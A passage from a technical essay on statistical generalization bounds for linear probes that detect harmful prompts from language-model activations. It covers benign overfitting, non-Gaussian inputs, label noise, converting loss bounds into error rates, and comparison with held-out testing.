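They consider every bound that depends only on the learned model, n and δ, is valid for all "unit-scale" distributions (roughly, those whose inputs and labels have tails no heavier than a standard normal's), and worsens by at most a constant factor when the amount of data doubles. For any such bound and most sample sizes, there are sources with Gaussian inputs on which the true excess loss is very likely to be at most a constant times 1/√n, while the bound exceeds a fixed positive constant with probability at least one half.

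The proof compares a Gaussian source with a finite one. The Gaussian source has one strong direction and about n² weak ones, a geometry that makes overfitting benign. The finite source's only possible inputs are 2n draws from the Gaussian source, all equally likely. Labels stay random, so the same input can receive different labels if it is drawn more than once.

Bartlett and Long calculate that about 1.39n draws from the finite source contain n different inputs on average. The minimum-norm solution depends only on these inputs and the average label of each. Merging the repeats leaves n independent Gaussian inputs with slightly less noisy labels. A Gaussian source with the same reduced label noise therefore produces the same trained models with the same probabilities.

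These models do badly on the finite source. About 35% of its inputs occur exactly once in the training data. On each of them the model repeats a single noisy label, and a fresh label differs from it by two independent noise values. The expected squared error is 2σ², which is σ² more than necessary, so the excess loss is at least 0.35σ². On the Gaussian source a fresh input is never a repeat, and the excess loss vanishes as n grows. Since the formula depends only on the model and the number of examples, it can't distinguish the two cases. It has to be at least 0.35σ² to be valid for the finite source, which makes it too high for the Gaussian one. (The sample sizes differ, 1.39n compared with n, which is why the theorem needs the condition about doubling the data.)

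### Whether the training error helps

Koehler and colleagues reply that their bound uses the training error and limits the total loss. They are correct, but this helps a certifier only a little.

The training error distinguishes the two sources as Bartlett and Long constructed them. No model can fit repeated inputs with conflicting labels, so the training loss on the finite source is about 0.28σ² instead of zero. This difference disappears if the team removes duplicates before training. Suppose a source can produce 2,000 prompts, the training set contains 1,000 of them once each, the geometry is benign and σ² is 0.19. The training loss is zero and the norm formula gives about 0.19. But a fresh prompt repeats a training prompt half the time, with an expected loss of 0.38, so the true loss is about 0.285. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a source with 2,000 possible inputs is not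 Gaussian. But no test on the 1,000 distinct prompts could detect that, because they have exactly the same distribution as 1,000 independent Gaussian inputs.

Repeated inputs do less damage when the limit is on total loss rather than excess loss. The expected loss on a repeated input is 2σ², so repeats can raise the total to at most about twice the noise level, while the excess loss can rise from almost nothing to σ². An engineer who only needs a total loss below 0.5 could tolerate this, but not one who needs to show that the probe is close to the best possible.

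The raw prompts are more useful than the training error. If 1,000 draws contain no exact repeat, a birthday-problem calculation lets the engineer be 95% confident that the source has more than about 167,000 equally likely prompts. A fresh prompt then has at most a 0.6% chance of being in the training set. Bartlett and Long's theorem doesn't rule out this check, because it concerns formulas that use only the trained model, n and δ.

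However, access to the training data doesn't solve the problem in general. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) considers bounds that may use both the model and the whole training set. Its result applies to classes of models that can produce every possible labelling of some set of d points, trained on at most d/2 examples. For linear classifiers with 4,096 weights, d = 4,096, so the result covers training on 1,000 prompts. No estimate then comes within about 12.5 percentage points of the true error rate for every training algorithm and every source, even without label noise. A bound that is valid for all of them must therefore be loose for some combination of algorithm and source. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that tight bounds need assumptions about the source or the algorithm, and they note that their result doesn't apply to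 estimates from a validation set.

### Templates and near-duplicates

Safety datasets can resemble the finite source even without exact repeats, because their prompts are often written to a plan, filled in from templates, or generated as variations of one request. No published theorem seems to cover this case, so applying Bartlett and Long's construction to it is an inference.

Suppose a team writes 100 independent prompts, makes ten slightly different versions of each and gives all ten the same label. The 1,000 activation vectors can all be distinct, and the probe can fit them exactly. Fitting the extra versions hardly lengthens w, since they are close to the originals and have the same labels. But the formula ‖w‖² · Tr Σ / n divides by 1,000 instead of 100. If the bound for the originals alone was 0.19, equal to the noise level, it falls to about 0.019, which is lower than the loss any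 predictor can achieve on new prompts from the same writers.

Near-duplicates with opposite labels have the reverse effect. If two inputs are a distance t apart and have labels +1 and −1, w must have length at least 2/t, so a close pair raises the bound. XSTest's matched safe and unsafe prompts may do this if their activations are similar. Copies that share a label are the dangerous ones, including those that repeat the same labelling mistake.

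The engineer can also detect such copies from the inner products used to estimate R(Σ). In the example with ten versions of each prompt, if the true R(Σ) is 4,096, the corrected estimate falls to about 108, close to the number of originals. Inputs that really vary in only about a hundred directions would give the same estimate, so the engineer should also check individual pairs. Among 1,000 independent Gaussian inputs with 4,096 equal variances, the largest pairwise cosine would be about 0.08, so a pair with a cosine of 0.9 almost certainly includes a copy.

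A cautious engineer would count each template as one example. The engineer can still train on all the prompts, choose one prompt per template at random and compute the bound from those alone, because the bound holds for every weight vector simultaneously. XSTest has 450 prompts but only 18 types. If the types are the independent units, n is 18, far below the 1,350 that the explicit bound requires.

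## What depends on the inputs being Gaussian

Koehler and colleagues expected their bound to extend beyond Gaussian inputs, partly because other researchers had already done this for other applications of Gordon's theorem. Five years later, the evidence supports this for the Euclidean norm when all inputs have nearly the same length. The bound can fail when input lengths vary, and can fail badly for some other norms.

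### Simulations with eight kinds of input

Zhou and colleagues tested the expectation in an appendix to their 2022 paper, the one that allows labels of ±1. They generated inputs with independent coordinates from eight distributions, including coin flips (±1), uniform and Poisson values, and several with much heavier tails than a Gaussian, such as the log-normal. Each training set had 300 examples. They fitted linear models with a penalty on the squared length of the weights and compared the test loss with

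(√L̂ + ‖w‖√(Tr Σ₂/n))²,

multiplied by a constant close to 1. With three signal features and 2,997 junk features, this value followed the test loss closely at every penalty strength. The distribution of the inputs made little difference, and neither did replacing the linear labels by a nonlinear function with uneven noise.

This was a mild test, because variations in independent coordinates average out when their squares are summed. Even with log-normal coordinates, the squared length of the junk part typically varies by only about 19% from one input to the next, compared with 2.6% for Gaussian coordinates. The coordinates of a real activation vector may not be independent.

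In the same appendix, Zhou and colleagues report that with a penalty on the ℓ₁ norm (the sum of the weights' absolute values), the formula based on the expected largest coordinate of an input was too small to be a valid upper bound on the test loss. They instead used Rademacher complexity, which adds up the training inputs with random signs before taking the largest coordinate. The two calculations agree for Gaussian inputs but not for coin-flip inputs.

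### What it costs to absorb noise

In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) explain why the choice of norm matters. They study the ℓₚ norms, where ‖w‖ₚ is the p-th root of the sum of |wⱼ|ᵖ. Setting p = 2 gives the Euclidean length, and p = ∞ gives the largest absolute weight. Their setting resembles the junk-features model, with many junk coordinates to fit the residuals that the signal weights leave. For any choice of signal weights, let z be the list of these n residuals. The minimum-norm interpolator minimizes the combined norm of the signal and junk weights, so its choice of signal weights depends on how much norm the junk weights need to fit z exactly.

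By convex duality, the smallest ℓp norm of junk weights that fit the residuals z equals the largest value of ⟨z, λ⟩ over vectors λ ∈ ℝⁿ with ‖Xⱼᵀλ‖_q ≤ 1, where Xⱼ holds the junk coordinates of the training inputs and 1/p + 1/q = 1. If the junk is Gaussian, then for any fixed λ, Xⱼᵀλ has the same distribution as a single junk vector multiplied by the length of λ. With enough junk coordinates, the constraint therefore depends almost entirely on the length of λ. The allowed vectors then nearly fill a Euclidean ball, which makes the smallest norm approximately proportional to ‖z‖₂. Minimising it nearly minimises the average squared residual, as least squares does, so the signal weights end up close to the correct ones.

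This shortcut requires Gaussian inputs. Without them, each entry of Xⱼᵀλ is still a weighted sum of n independent numbers, which by the central limit theorem is nearly Gaussian if no single weight dominates. The best λ may contain a few dominant entries, but Barzilai and Shamir show that setting them to zero has little effect because the residuals are fairly even in size. The largest is only about √(log n / n) times the length of z, or 8% for 1,000 examples. The allowed region therefore still behaves like a ball for the directions that matter.

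This argument works for every p above 1. It assumes that the input coordinates are independent, with mean zero and sub-Gaussian tails, and that the noise is sub-Gaussian and independent of the inputs. For k signal coordinates of comparable variance and N junk coordinates with variance s² each, overfitting is benign if k is far below n and

s² · N^(2/q) · k^max(2/p − 1, 0) ≪ n ≪ N^min(2/q, 1).

The left-hand condition keeps the junk weak enough that predictions depend mainly on the signal coordinates. The right-hand condition ensures there is enough junk to absorb the noise, and it becomes much harder to meet as p approaches 1. With 1,000 examples, N has to be far above 1,000 for p = 2, far above 32,000 for p = 1.5 and far above 32 million for p = 1.25. For p of 2 or more, these conditions match those of Koehler and colleagues but don't require Gaussian inputs.

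### A norm for which the Gaussian result misleads

For p = 1 the argument breaks down, and Barzilai and Shamir prove that the conclusion can fail too. Their example has one signal coordinate equal to ±1 and junk coordinates equal to ±s, all independent fair coin flips, with s below 1. The correct weights are all zero, so the labels are pure noise. For a suitable sub-Gaussian noise distribution and more than 2n · 2ⁿ coordinates, every interpolator with the smallest ℓ₁ norm has, with probability at least 1/5, an excess loss of at least

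σ² · log(n) / 9.

For 1,000 examples that is 0.77σ², and it grows with n. Gaussian inputs with the same covariance and enough coordinates give benign overfitting.

With that many coin-flip coordinates, every possible pattern of n signs very probably appears as some junk coordinate's values across the training set. Weighted sums of these patterns can fit the residuals. For two examples with residuals (1, 0.5), take 0.75 of the pattern (1, 1) and 0.25 of the pattern (1, −1). The weights add up to 1, the larger of the two residuals, so fitting the smaller one adds nothing to the total. In general, the ℓ₁ norm needed to fit the residuals is the largest absolute residual divided by s, so the interpolator's signal weight reduces that residual instead of the average.

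Suppose 999 of 1,000 label errors range from −0.5 to 0.5, reaching both limits, and the other is 3. Least squares moves the signal weight by about 0.003 in response to the outlier. The ℓ₁ interpolator moves it by 1.25, because that lowers the largest residual from 3 to 1.75, the minimum any weight can achieve. This adds 1.25² ≈ 1.56 to the loss on new inputs.

The width formula greatly underestimates this model's loss. The largest junk coordinate of every input is exactly s, and the interpolator's ℓ₁ norm is 1.25 + 1.75/s. The leading term of Koehler and colleagues' ℓ₁ bound is therefore (1.25s + 1.75)²/1,000, which is below 0.01, while the loss exceeds 1.5. Rademacher complexity gives a loose but valid bound between 3 and 9, consistent with Zhou and colleagues' simulations.

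This example needs about 10³⁰⁴ coordinates for 1,000 prompts, so no probe could reproduce it. But it shows that a norm bound for Gaussian inputs need not hold for other inputs with the same covariance, even if their coordinates are all independent and bounded.

### Theorems about one estimator

The positive theorem for p above 1 covers only the exact minimum-norm interpolator, so it doesn't supply the certificate missing for non-Gaussian inputs. An engineer whose optimiser stops at 1.1 times the minimum norm gets no guarantee from it.

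Nobody can evaluate the limit on the excess loss either, because it is a constant C times a sum of four terms, and C is an unspecified polynomial in quantities that include the noise level, its inverse and the norm of the true weights. The theorem requires the sum to be at most 1/C. For p of 2 or more, one of the terms is n · log(nN/δ)/N. With 1,000 prompts, at most 4,096 junk activations and 95% confidence, this term alone is at least 4.4. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 200,000 junk activations.

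Two other papers from 2026 share the main title *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*. The one by Kur and Bizeul gives error rates for p between 1 and 2 that are sharp up to constants and logarithms, for inputs with independent, symmetric, sub-Gaussian coordinates. It requires equal variance in every direction, Gaussian noise and a signal that depends on a handful of coordinates. The part of the error due to noise lies between

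C₁^(1/(p−1)) · n/d and C₂^(1/(p−1)) · n/d,

for two unspecified constants above 1. Theorists reasonably call this sharp, because it pins down how the error depends on n and d. As a number it says very little. At p = 1.1 the exponent is 10, so constants of 2 and 3 would put the error anywhere between about 1,000 and 59,000 times n/d.

The other paper, by Kur and Pathak, deals with p = 1. It derives the known error rate for Gaussian inputs of equal variance, about σ²/log(d/n), from the geometry of random polytopes instead of Gordon's theorem, which is a Gaussian tool. The proof still assumes Gaussian inputs, and the coin-flip example suggests that the assumption matters for this norm.

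### Inputs of different lengths

For the Euclidean norm, the known failures come from inputs whose lengths vary. In the junk-features model, all junk parts have the same length, so memorising an error of a given size takes the same amount of norm on every example. If some junk parts are longer, errors on those examples take less norm to memorise.

Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, analysed the minimum-norm interpolator when the signal part of an input may have any distribution and the junk parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular. As the data grow, the signal weights approach the solution of a least-squares problem that weights each input in inverse proportion to the squared length of its junk part. If the labels are a linear score plus independent noise, this weighting does no harm, because the correct signal weights are best however the inputs are weighted.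 Otherwise, the interpolator generally converges to the wrong predictor.

This matters for the probe because labels of ±1 are rarely a linear score plus independent noise. Suppose half of the prompts have junk parts with squared length 1 and half with squared length 3. Suppose the best weight on some signal direction of variance 1 is 0.9 for the first half and 0.3 for the second. The best single weight is 0.6, but the interpolator puts three times as much emphasis on the first half and gives 0.75. This adds about 0.02 to the loss, however many prompts the engineer collects.

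Classification depends less on the inputs being Gaussian. Shamir proves that the largest-margin classifier, which training with logistic loss approaches, minimises a weighted squared hinge loss on the signal coordinates. This loss penalises a score only if it falls short of 1 on the correct side. The weights are the same as before, but minimising a distorted penalty often still gives a good decision boundary. For nearly any distribution of the signal, overfitting remains benign for at least some positive amount of label noise.

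A distorted predictor is less accurate, but a certificate depends more on whether the bound stays above the true loss. *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where it does not. The signal x₁ is standard normal, the junk part is a Gaussian vector multiplied by 1 + |x₁|, and the label is (1 + |x₁|)². The signal and the junk are uncorrelated but strongly dependent. When the averages are worked out, the norm formula gives the minimum-norm interpolator a loss of at most about 12.9, but no linear predictor without a constant offset can achieve a loss below about 19.6.

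Their analysis also indicates when the formula errs in the dangerous direction. Write h² for the squared length of an input's junk part relative to some fixed value, and r for the error of the best signal weights on that input. To leading order the formula gives

(average of h²) × (average of r²/h²),

whereas the true loss is at least the average of r². If the errors have nothing to do with the lengths, the formula is too high, which is safe. With squared lengths of 1 and 3 it overstates a loss of 0.19 by a third, giving 0.25. The formula is too low if the errors grow faster than the squared length. Suppose that annotators label the short half of the prompts perfectly and mislabel about one in ten of the long half, so that the noise level is 0 for the first and 0.38 for the second. The true loss is again at least 0.19, but the formula gives 0.13. This pattern is plausible for safety data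 if unusual prompts are both harder to label and further from the average activation.

Zhou and colleagues can still prove a bound for this model, but on a reweighted loss in which each squared error is divided by h². If h² has a known maximum, this also bounds the ordinary loss, which is at most that maximum times the reweighted loss. In the example with careless labels, this gives 3 × 0.063 = 0.19, which is exactly right. The bound made only of observable quantities puts the longest input into the formula instead of the average one, and this result is a reason, besides caution, for that choice.

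The example also contradicts the broader hope, called Gaussian universality, that a model trained on non-Gaussian inputs has the same training and test error, in the limit, as one trained on Gaussian inputs with the same covariance. Zhou and colleagues list several papers from 2020 to 2023 that prove versions of this in particular settings. Universality can't hold for all inputs, because a Gaussian tail with many comparable directions has a nearly constant length, whereas in this example the length keeps varying however much data there is. In their 2022 paper, Zhou and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to apply universality arguments to their general bound, which has to hold for many predictors at once.

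### Are activations Gaussian enough?

The activations of a language model are not exactly Gaussian. In many models, a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, and methods for storing activations at low precision often treat them separately. Activations also tend to cluster by the subject of the prompt. A useful detector of harm is evidence of two overlapping clusters, because the average activation along its direction differs between harmful and harmless prompts.

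Some of these departures are more harmful than others. If a coordinate is always large, subtracting its average solves the problem. If a coordinate varies widely across all prompts, or if cluster averages differ along a few directions, the engineer can assign those directions to Σ₁, where the proof relies less on Gaussian inputs. This splitting needs many more examples, however. Variation within clusters remains a problem. If prompts in one cluster vary more than those in another, or if some coordinates are enormous only for occasional prompts, the lengths of the junk parts differ, and the failure just described becomes possible.

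The engineer can check the lengths with little computation and no labels. For Gaussian inputs with 4,096 equal variances, the squared length should vary by about 2.2% around its mean, and 1,000 prompts are enough to measure that spread accurately. In the example with squared lengths of 1 and 3, the spread is 50%, which would be easy to detect. The same check works for the junk part alone once the engineer has chosen a split. The engineer could also rescale every activation vector so that its junk part has the same length. That removes the uneven weighting in Shamir's result but changes which linear predictors are available.

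A sample of this size can also detect non-Gaussian behaviour along a direction chosen in advance. The usual measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardised value, which is 3 for a Gaussian. With 1,000 prompts, its typical sampling error is 0.15. Tsatsos's probes ranked a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one about 90% of the time. If the scores in each class are Gaussian with equal spread and the classes are equally common, the kurtosis across all prompts is about 2.6. A sample of 1,000 prompts would therefore usually reveal the two clusters.

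The Gaussian assumption is hard to confirm because it covers every direction at once. With more activations than prompts, some direction always looks far from Gaussian in the sample. For example, the interpolating probe's scores on the training prompts are all exactly +1 or −1, even if the inputs come from a perfect Gaussian. The engineer therefore can't treat every odd-looking direction as evidence against the assumption, and checking a few fixed directions leaves the others untested. Even a sample with no visible defect can come from a non-Gaussian source, as Bartlett and Long's finite source shows.

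Rare inputs set a further limit. If one prompt in 1,000 produces an extreme activation vector, a sample of 1,000 misses all such prompts 37% of the time. A sample that contains none rules out only frequencies above 0.3%, at 95% confidence. These prompts can add a lot to the population loss because the error is squared. If one prompt in 1,000 has a score of 11 and a label of +1, it adds 0.1. The engineer can limit this effect by clipping every score to the range from −1 to 1, which never increases the error when labels are ±1. The squared error is then at most 4, and unseen prompts with a frequency of 0.3% can add no more than 0.012. The bound still requires the other 99.7% of inputs to behave like Gaussian ones.

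## From a bound on loss to a rate of failure

Even for well-behaved inputs, the theorem bounds a loss, whereas a safety claim is about the fraction of requests the probe gets wrong. A one-line derivation turns the bound on the loss into a bound on that fraction, but the resulting bound can be far above the true error rate.

### Every error costs at least one

Let s be the probe's score for a prompt, and suppose the probe flags the prompt as harmful if s is positive. If the label y is ±1 and the score has the wrong sign, then ys ≤ 0. Since y² = 1,

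(y − s)² = (1 − ys)² ≥ 1.

Each error therefore adds at least 1 to the total squared loss, and correct answers never reduce it. So the error rate is at most the average squared loss, and a bound of 0.19 on that average certifies an error rate of at most 19%.

Squared loss also penalises correct scores for being too large. A harmful prompt with a score of 3 has a loss of 4, even though the probe classifies it correctly. The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys)², removes that penalty and never exceeds the squared loss. It is still at least 1 for every error, so its average is also an upper bound on the error rate.

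A weight vector has zero squared hinge loss if ys ≥ 1 on every training prompt. The shortest such vector is the largest-margin classifier. It can't be longer than the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ, which meets the stricter condition ys = 1, but it may be the same length. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) proves that for Gaussian inputs with enough weak directions, the two vectors are very likely to be identical.

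### Extending the theorem to labels of ±1

To allow labels of ±1, Zhou et al. (2022) set aside the few directions on which the label depends and apply Gordon's theorem only to the rest, whose covariance is Σ⊥. These remaining directions carry no information about the label, but training can use them to memorise it. After Gordon's replacement, they only shift the n training scores, and the squared shifts sum to at most C(w)², where C(w) is about ‖w‖√(Tr Σ⊥).

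To find out how far such shifts can lower the training loss, charge a price λ for each unit of squared shift. The best achievable result on one example is then

f_λ(s, y) = min over u of f(u, y) + λ(u − s)²,

where f is the loss, s the score before the shift and u the score after it. This is the Moreau envelope of f, a standard way of smoothing a function. Because the total squared shift is limited, the training loss is at least the average of f_λ minus λC(w)²/n. That average depends on only a few directions, so it is close to its expected value. Up to small terms, this gives

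E f_λ ≤ L̂(w) + λ · C(w)²/n.

For most losses, the left-hand side is the expected value of a different, milder loss. Squared loss keeps its form. If a score is off by r, the cheapest compromise moves it by r/(1 + λ), and the total comes to λ/(1 + λ) times r². The squared hinge loss behaves in the same way. A score that falls short of 1 by r is off by r, and a score beyond 1 costs nothing before or after smoothing. We can therefore multiply both sides by (1 + λ)/λ and choose the best λ, which gives

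L(w) ≤ (√L̂(w) + C(w)/√n)².

This is the regression formula, with squared hinge loss on both sides. For a classifier with zero training loss, the main term is again ‖w‖² · Tr Σ⊥ / n.

As with squared loss, the full theorem bounds only a fraction of L(w), but the condition on the tails of the loss is harder to meet. For Gaussian inputs whose labels follow the sign of one coordinate, with 5% of the labels flipped, a guarantee at 95% confidence for weight vectors of every length needs at least 1.3 million examples for the bounded fraction to be positive. With the tail constant that Zhou and colleagues prove, it needs about 180 million. Without label noise, the condition fails for very long weight vectors, and the engineer has to cap the length in advance.

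Let w♯ be the weights with the lowest expected squared hinge loss. The theorem also implies that the largest-margin classifier's expected squared hinge loss approaches that of w♯ as n/R(Σ⊥) and ‖w♯‖² · Tr Σ⊥ / n go to zero, provided that the label depends on few directions compared with n and the tail condition holds. These are essentially the conditions for benign overfitting in regression.

A nearly optimal loss doesn't always mean a nearly optimal error rate, as a counterexample by Shamir shows. Zhou and colleagues prove that it does for classifiers without an offset, if the label depends on a single score ⟨w*, x⟩ and the more likely label always has the sign of that score. Any part of w unrelated to w* adds independent noise to the probe's score, which raises the average of a convex loss. Weights with a nearly optimal loss must therefore point almost exactly along w*.

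### Flipped labels

The three calculations that follow, one for flipped labels and two for noiseless ones, are original and ignore lower-order terms.

Suppose annotators flip a fraction p of the labels at random. On a prompt whose true label is +1, a score s between −1 and 1 has an expected loss of

(1 − p)(1 − s)² + p(1 + s)²

under either loss. The minimum is at s = 1 − 2p, where the expected loss is 4p(1 − p), and scores outside this range do no better. No valid bound on either loss can therefore go below 4p(1 − p), which is 19% at p = 5% and about 4% at p = 1%. This is the noise floor from regression, now read as a failure rate. To certify an error rate of 1%, annotators would have to mislabel fewer than one prompt in 400, and for 0.01% fewer than one in 40,000.

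If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector disagrees with only that 5%, so the certified rate is almost four times too high. The largest-margin classifier can approach 5% even though it fits every wrong label. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) prove this in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* by analysing the error rate directly, for two classes with opposite centres. Their proof needs mild limits on the tails and nearly perpendicular inputs within each class once the centre is subtracted, but the inputs need not be Gaussian or equal in length. If the features have equal variance and only their fourth moments are bounded, the result requires more than a constant times n² features, where n is the number of prompts. For 1,000 prompts that is at least a million times the constant, and a probe has 4,096. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers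 with a Bias Term* (2025) extends the analysis to classifiers with a constant offset, which most probes have, and shows that the extra conditions the offset requires are most demanding when labels are noisy.

An engineer who knows p can subtract the floor. On any prompt where the score has the wrong sign for the true label, the expected loss is at least 1, which exceeds the floor by at least (1 − 2p)². The rate of true errors is therefore at most

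(L − 4p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p)².

With the earlier bound of 0.21, this correction certifies a failure rate of at most 2.5% if p is exactly 5%, but the limit rises to 7.1% if p could be as low as 3.9%. The correction also assumes the same error rate on every kind of prompt.

The factor of four comes from the loss functions, and a probe that doesn't interpolate can avoid it. Instead of a squared loss, put into the general theorem the share of training prompts with ys below 1, and set λ = 1. A wrong answer on a fresh prompt still costs 1 after smoothing, so the error rate is at most

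(share of training prompts with ys < 1) + C(w)²/n,

up to small terms. (This is an inference from the theorem of Zhou and colleagues, which they do not state.) A probe that leaves the 5% of wrong labels unfitted could in principle get a certificate close to 5%. For an interpolator the share is zero, but its weights are so long that the other term is already at least 0.19.

### A perfect classifier with a loss of 0.36

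Now remove the label noise. Let the label be the sign of x₁, one standard Gaussian coordinate of the input. The weight vector that gives every prompt the score c·x₁, for any positive c, classifies every input correctly. Its squared loss is

1 − 2c · E|x₁| + c² = 1 − 2c√(2/π) + c².

The squared loss is lowest at c ≈ 0.80, where it equals 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, and no other linear score does better. A certificate based on squared loss therefore cannot guarantee an error rate below 36%, even for a classifier that makes no errors, however much data the engineer collects. The loss is high because the scores vary with x₁ while the labels are always 1 or −1.

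The gap can be even larger after training. Muthukumar and colleagues describe a fitted model by two numbers: the share of the true signal that survives in its weights (SU), and the standard deviation of the false signal that the other features add to a fresh score (CN). For Gaussian inputs without noise, the squared error against the true real-valued score and the error rate are

(1 − SU)² + CN² and ½ − arctan(SU/CN)/π.

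A model that always outputs zero has a squared error of 1. If SU is 0.05 and CN is 0.005, the squared error is 0.90, which is barely better, but the error rate is only 3.2%. Squared error is low only if the signal survives almost intact, while the error rate is low as long as the surviving signal is much larger than the contamination.

They also show that this happens systematically. One family of their examples has n^1.5 features, of which √n have a larger variance, and these stand out less as a parameter q increases. Below q = 0.5, the minimum-norm interpolator succeeds on both squared error and error rate as n grows. Between 0.5 and 0.75, its squared error approaches that of the zero model while its error rate goes to zero. Above 0.75, it does no better than guessing. In the middle range, the scores on fresh inputs shrink towards zero, so the squared hinge loss also approaches 1, and a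 valid bound on either loss certifies nothing about the error rate, even though the classifier is almost perfect.

Rescaling the weights doesn't help. Multiplying an interpolator's weights by a number a between 0 and 1 leaves its decisions unchanged, but raises the root of its training loss to 1 − a and lowers the norm term to a·C(w)/√n. The sum of these two terms is linear in a, so the best bound is either the original one or 1.

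Classification isn't always easier than regression. Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, study two classes with opposite centres and some flipped labels. When the centres are very far apart, the paper's conditions for benign overfitting are exactly those for regression.

### Prompts near the boundary

Squared hinge loss does better on the noiseless labels because a larger c reduces it. Only prompts with |x₁| below 1/c have nonzero loss. They make up about 0.80/c of all prompts and have an average loss of one third, so the expected loss is about 0.266/c.

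A larger c also makes the weights longer. Shamir shows how the two effects combine when the other parts of the inputs are perpendicular to each other. Let T be the trace of the remaining covariance, so that each of those parts has a squared length of about T. A prompt that x₁ already scores at 1 or more on the correct side needs no memorising. Every other prompt adds the square of its shortfall, divided by T, to the squared length of w, as in the junk-features model. The total is c² plus n/T times the average squared shortfall. Multiplying by T/n gives the value of the bound,

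0.266/c + c²T/n.

The minimum is at c = (0.133 · n/T)^⅓, where the bound equals about 0.78 · (T/n)^⅓. It falls only as n^(−1/3), so ten times more precision takes a thousand times more data:

| Certified error rate | Training examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 480·T |
| 1% | 480,000·T |
| 0.01% | 5 × 10¹¹·T |

With T = 10, as in the earlier junk-features example, certifying a failure rate of at most 1% takes 4.8 million training examples. The classifier gets practically every new input right with far fewer, and about 300 held-out prompts without an error would support the same claim.

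These figures are optimistic for a probe, because they assume far more directions than examples. A probe with 4,096 activations can't memorise the shortfalls of millions of prompts so easily. If the shortfalls remain as training loss instead, the bound for the weights c·x₁ gains a cross term, and certifying a 1% failure rate takes about 3.2 million·T examples.

The slow rate comes from prompts close to the boundary, which the classifier gets right but scores near zero. If |x₁| were never below 0.5, which isn't true of Gaussian inputs, setting c = 2 would remove the loss. The bound would then be 4T/n, and 400·T examples would be enough to bring it down to 1%.

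Margin bounds go straight to the error rate and don't need Gaussian inputs. The margin of a prompt is its distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the classifier gets it wrong. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, prove that if all inputs have length at most 1 and every training prompt has a margin of at least γ, the error rate is at most a constant times

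ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n.

A more general version allows some training prompts to have smaller margins and adds their share to the bound. Together with an earlier lower bound by Grønlund and others, it settles how the worst-case error depends on the margin and the number of examples. It doesn't give the constant, so it can't produce a certificate as it stands. The more general bound also wouldn't remove the problem with the boundary. If we cap the input lengths at about √T, balancing the terms for the labels sign(x₁) gives n^(−1/3) again, up to logarithmic factors.

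### Averages and rare failures

Even a probe with a certified error rate of 1% can pass every harmful request if, as in the earlier example, only one request in a hundred is harmful. In general, the error rate within a group that makes up a share g of all requests is at most 0.01/g, which is 10% for a group with a tenth of the traffic.

The most dangerous kinds of request are even rarer. To certify that a probe misses at most 1% of a category that makes up one request in a thousand, the overall bound must be 0.001%. Reaching that bound takes about 5 × 10¹⁴·T examples, by the calculation for noiseless labels.

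The engineer could apply the bound to only the m training prompts from that category, which is valid because the bound holds for every weight vector at once. But this gives no improvement if T is about the same. The squared length of w, which grew from fitting all n prompts, is now divided by m instead of n. The result is n/m times the original bound, the same as dividing the original bound by the category's share. Collecting more prompts from the category does help. If they make up half of the training set, the limit for the category is twice the overall bound. With 5% of the labels wrong, that limit is still at least 38%.

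The average also counts every error equally, whether the model helps someone plan an attack or answers a mildly rude question. An engineer can weight each kind of mistake by its severity and bound the expected weighted error, but someone has to choose the weights, and the data has to include examples of the worst mistakes.

### Misses and false alarms

The simplest costs distinguish only misses, where the probe passes a harmful request, from false alarms. Suppose a miss is a times as bad as a false alarm, with a above 1, and multiply the squared hinge loss of every harmful prompt by a. A theorem that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023 covers this loss, although they do not discuss costs. It requires only that changing the score by one unit never changes the square root of the loss by more than some number √H. Here H = a, and up to small terms

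a · P(miss) + P(false alarm) ≤ (√L̂(w) + √a · C(w)/√n)²,

where L̂ is now the weighted training loss and both probabilities are shares of all prompts.

For example, suppose a = 10, a penalised probe has a weighted training loss of 0.05, and C(w)²/n is 0.01. The right-hand side is 0.29, so at most 2.9% of all prompts are harmful requests that the probe misses. With a penalty, weighting the loss also changes what the probe learns, because errors on harmful prompts add more to the training loss.

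Weighting the errors this way does not improve the bound for an interpolator. Its training loss is zero under any weighting, so training produces the same parameters w. The right-hand side becomes a · C(w)²/n, and dividing by a gives the same limit on misses as the unweighted bound.

What the engineer can still change is the threshold. Suppose the probe flags every prompt with a score above −0.5 instead of 0. A missed harmful prompt then has a score of −0.5 or less and a squared hinge loss of at least 1.5² = 2.25, while a false alarm has a loss of at least 0.5² = 0.25. Hence

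2.25 · P(miss) + 0.25 · P(false alarm) ≤ L.

If L is at most 0.19, a lower threshold can reduce the limit on misses from 19% to 8.4% of all prompts, but it raises the limit on false alarms to 76%. The engineer may choose the threshold after training, because the bound on L doesn't depend on it. Lowering it towards −1 brings the limit on misses down towards a quarter of L, or 4.75%, but the bound then no longer limits false alarms.

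## The bound compared with a held-out test

A held-out test can give a tighter upper bound on failures than the width bound can, without assumptions about the weight norm, input covariance or model architecture.

### Counting failures

Suppose a probe fails on an unknown share p of the prompts from some source, and the engineer tests it on m prompts drawn independently from that source. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^m. Let u be the failure rate at which this chance is exactly 5%. Then

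u = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m,

because ln 20 is about 3.0. An engineer who sees no failures reports that the failure rate is at most u. If p really is at most u, the report is correct. If p is higher, the report is wrong only when the test happens to produce no failures, which has a chance below 5%. So 300 prompts without a failure support a limit of 1%, and 30,000 support 0.01%.

If the test produces k failures, the limit is the largest p for which a result at least this good still has a 5% chance, that is, for which

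Σ (m choose i) · pⁱ(1 − p)^(m−i) ≥ 0.05,

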